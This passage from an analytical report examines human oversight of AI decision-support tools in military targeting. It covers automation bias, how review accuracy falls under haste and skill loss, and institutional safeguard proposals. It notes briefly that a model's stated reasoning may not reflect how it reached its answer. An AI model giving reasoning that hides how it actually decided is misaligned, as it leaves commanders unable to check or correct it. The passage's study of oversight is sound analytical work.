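A less drastic change is for the tool to state its assumptions along with its advice. It might recommend the northern road provided that the bridge can carry 40 tonnes and the town's map entry is still correct. The commander can check those two facts without redoing the analysis. For the school in Minab, one such fact would have been the age of the database entry. This works only if the tool lists the assumption that matters, and the raters in the study by Nias and colleagues found language models weak at making their assumptions clear.

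A tool can also offer several options, which makes it harder to fixate on one answer and lets the commander apply priorities the tool left out. But having several plans to choose from doesn't make an attack any safer if they all target the same wrongly listed building.

### Checking under pressure

All these methods take time, and saving time is a main reason armies want decision support. The ICRC warns that a system may merge several steps people used to carry out separately, leaving the user only to approve or reject the result. It also points out that US Army guidance recommends slowing down, or "tactical patience", to reduce civilian casualties.

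The team example shows how easily the benefit of a checker can disappear. If the commander is rushed and catches only a fifth of the system's errors instead of half, while still doubting a tenth of its correct advice, the team's accuracy falls from 84.6 to 80.4 percent, hardly better than the AI alone. If she still catches half the errors but is out of practice and decides only 60 percent of the doubted cases correctly, the team's accuracy is 82.8 percent. If both happen, it falls to 79.2 percent, which is worse than the AI alone.

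The problem remains even with better software. If the AI improves to 95 percent accuracy and the commander checks its recommendations as she did at first, the team is right only 93.9 percent of the time, because she now doubts nearly four correct recommendations for every wrong one. This average weights all mistakes equally, so her review may still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are the worst ones, such as strikes on civilians.

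People may also become less watchful as a system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Even when errors are rare, at least one becomes likely over many uses. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, consider a system that inspects an object in 30 images and has a 95 percent chance of being right about each. If the errors are independent, it has a 78.5 percent chance of making at least one. An officer who approves 30 such recommendations in an hour has the same chance of approving at least one that is wrong. Stadelmann and colleagues agree with earlier writers that a formal veto does not give a person meaningful control. They want users to know how the system tends to fail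 and to stay active in the decision.

There is less evidence about fading skills. Like Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, Rosen and Anderson-Samways worry that repeatedly deferring to a machine weakens people's own judgment, but their memo gives no measurements. Officers could stay in practice by deciding a sample of cases before they see the advice, then comparing their answers with the results.

### What institutions propose

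CSET (a research centre at Georgetown University), IAPS and the ICRC have proposed safeguards for military decision support. The proposals address different conditions for justified trust, and the evidence behind them varies.

| Proposal | Source | What it would mainly secure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanders set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a tool | CSET | Reliability, by keeping the tool near its tested range | Indirect: systems often fail in unfamiliar conditions |
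| Regular certification of units and records of mistakes | CSET | Reliability of people and software together | Indirect: teams can do worse than the AI alone |
| More testing, protection against tampering and standards for purchases | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Reliability | Indirect: experiments have revealed hidden faults |
| Training for operators, with examinations for lethal operations in CSET's version | CSET; Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The user's understanding of the system | Suggestive: the West Point comparison |
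| Readable records of the system's reasoning | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | The user's understanding of the system | Mixed: explanations may only raise acceptance |
| Time to deliberate and a second source of information | ICRC | The user's ability to check | Military experience, and the errors about the ship and the school |
| A named person accountable for each engagement | Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Someone answerable | A legal and moral argument more than a measured effect |

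Most of these measures concern the system or the user's knowledge of it. Training an operator to recognise a tool's limits is useful, but it does not give her the domain knowledge that could have exposed the error in Minab. The ICRC comes closest to asking for domain understanding, because it wants users to be able to challenge an output in the particular circumstances, which requires knowing both the situation and the software.

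A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. Using AI again was not an independent check on the report about the Chinese ship, and another program reading the same outdated database would have repeated the error about the school. The proposal for readable reasoning has a similar weakness, since the stated reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recognise this and suggest that the Pentagon could require the reasoning to be faithful as well as readable, but a purchasing rule cannot ensure that developers know how to make it so.

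Rosen and Anderson-Samways would also require people to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. If a careful review takes ten minutes, a list of 1,000 targets needs about 167 hours of work per stage. An army could meet this requirement by assigning more reviewers or by attacking fewer targets each day. The requirement would therefore act partly as a limit on the pace of attacks. This is consistent with the ICRC's call for more time, but the army would lose some of the advantage it bought the software for.

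The regular certification that CSET proposes could supply some of the missing evidence if units used it to test how well staff check a tool's advice. During an exercise, examiners could plant known errors in the advice, such as an outdated map entry or a route over a bridge that cannot bear the load, and count how many errors staff catch and how much correct advice they reject. Repeating the exercise at the pace of a real operation, and again after a year of using the tool, would help measure how much haste and lack of practice weaken human review.
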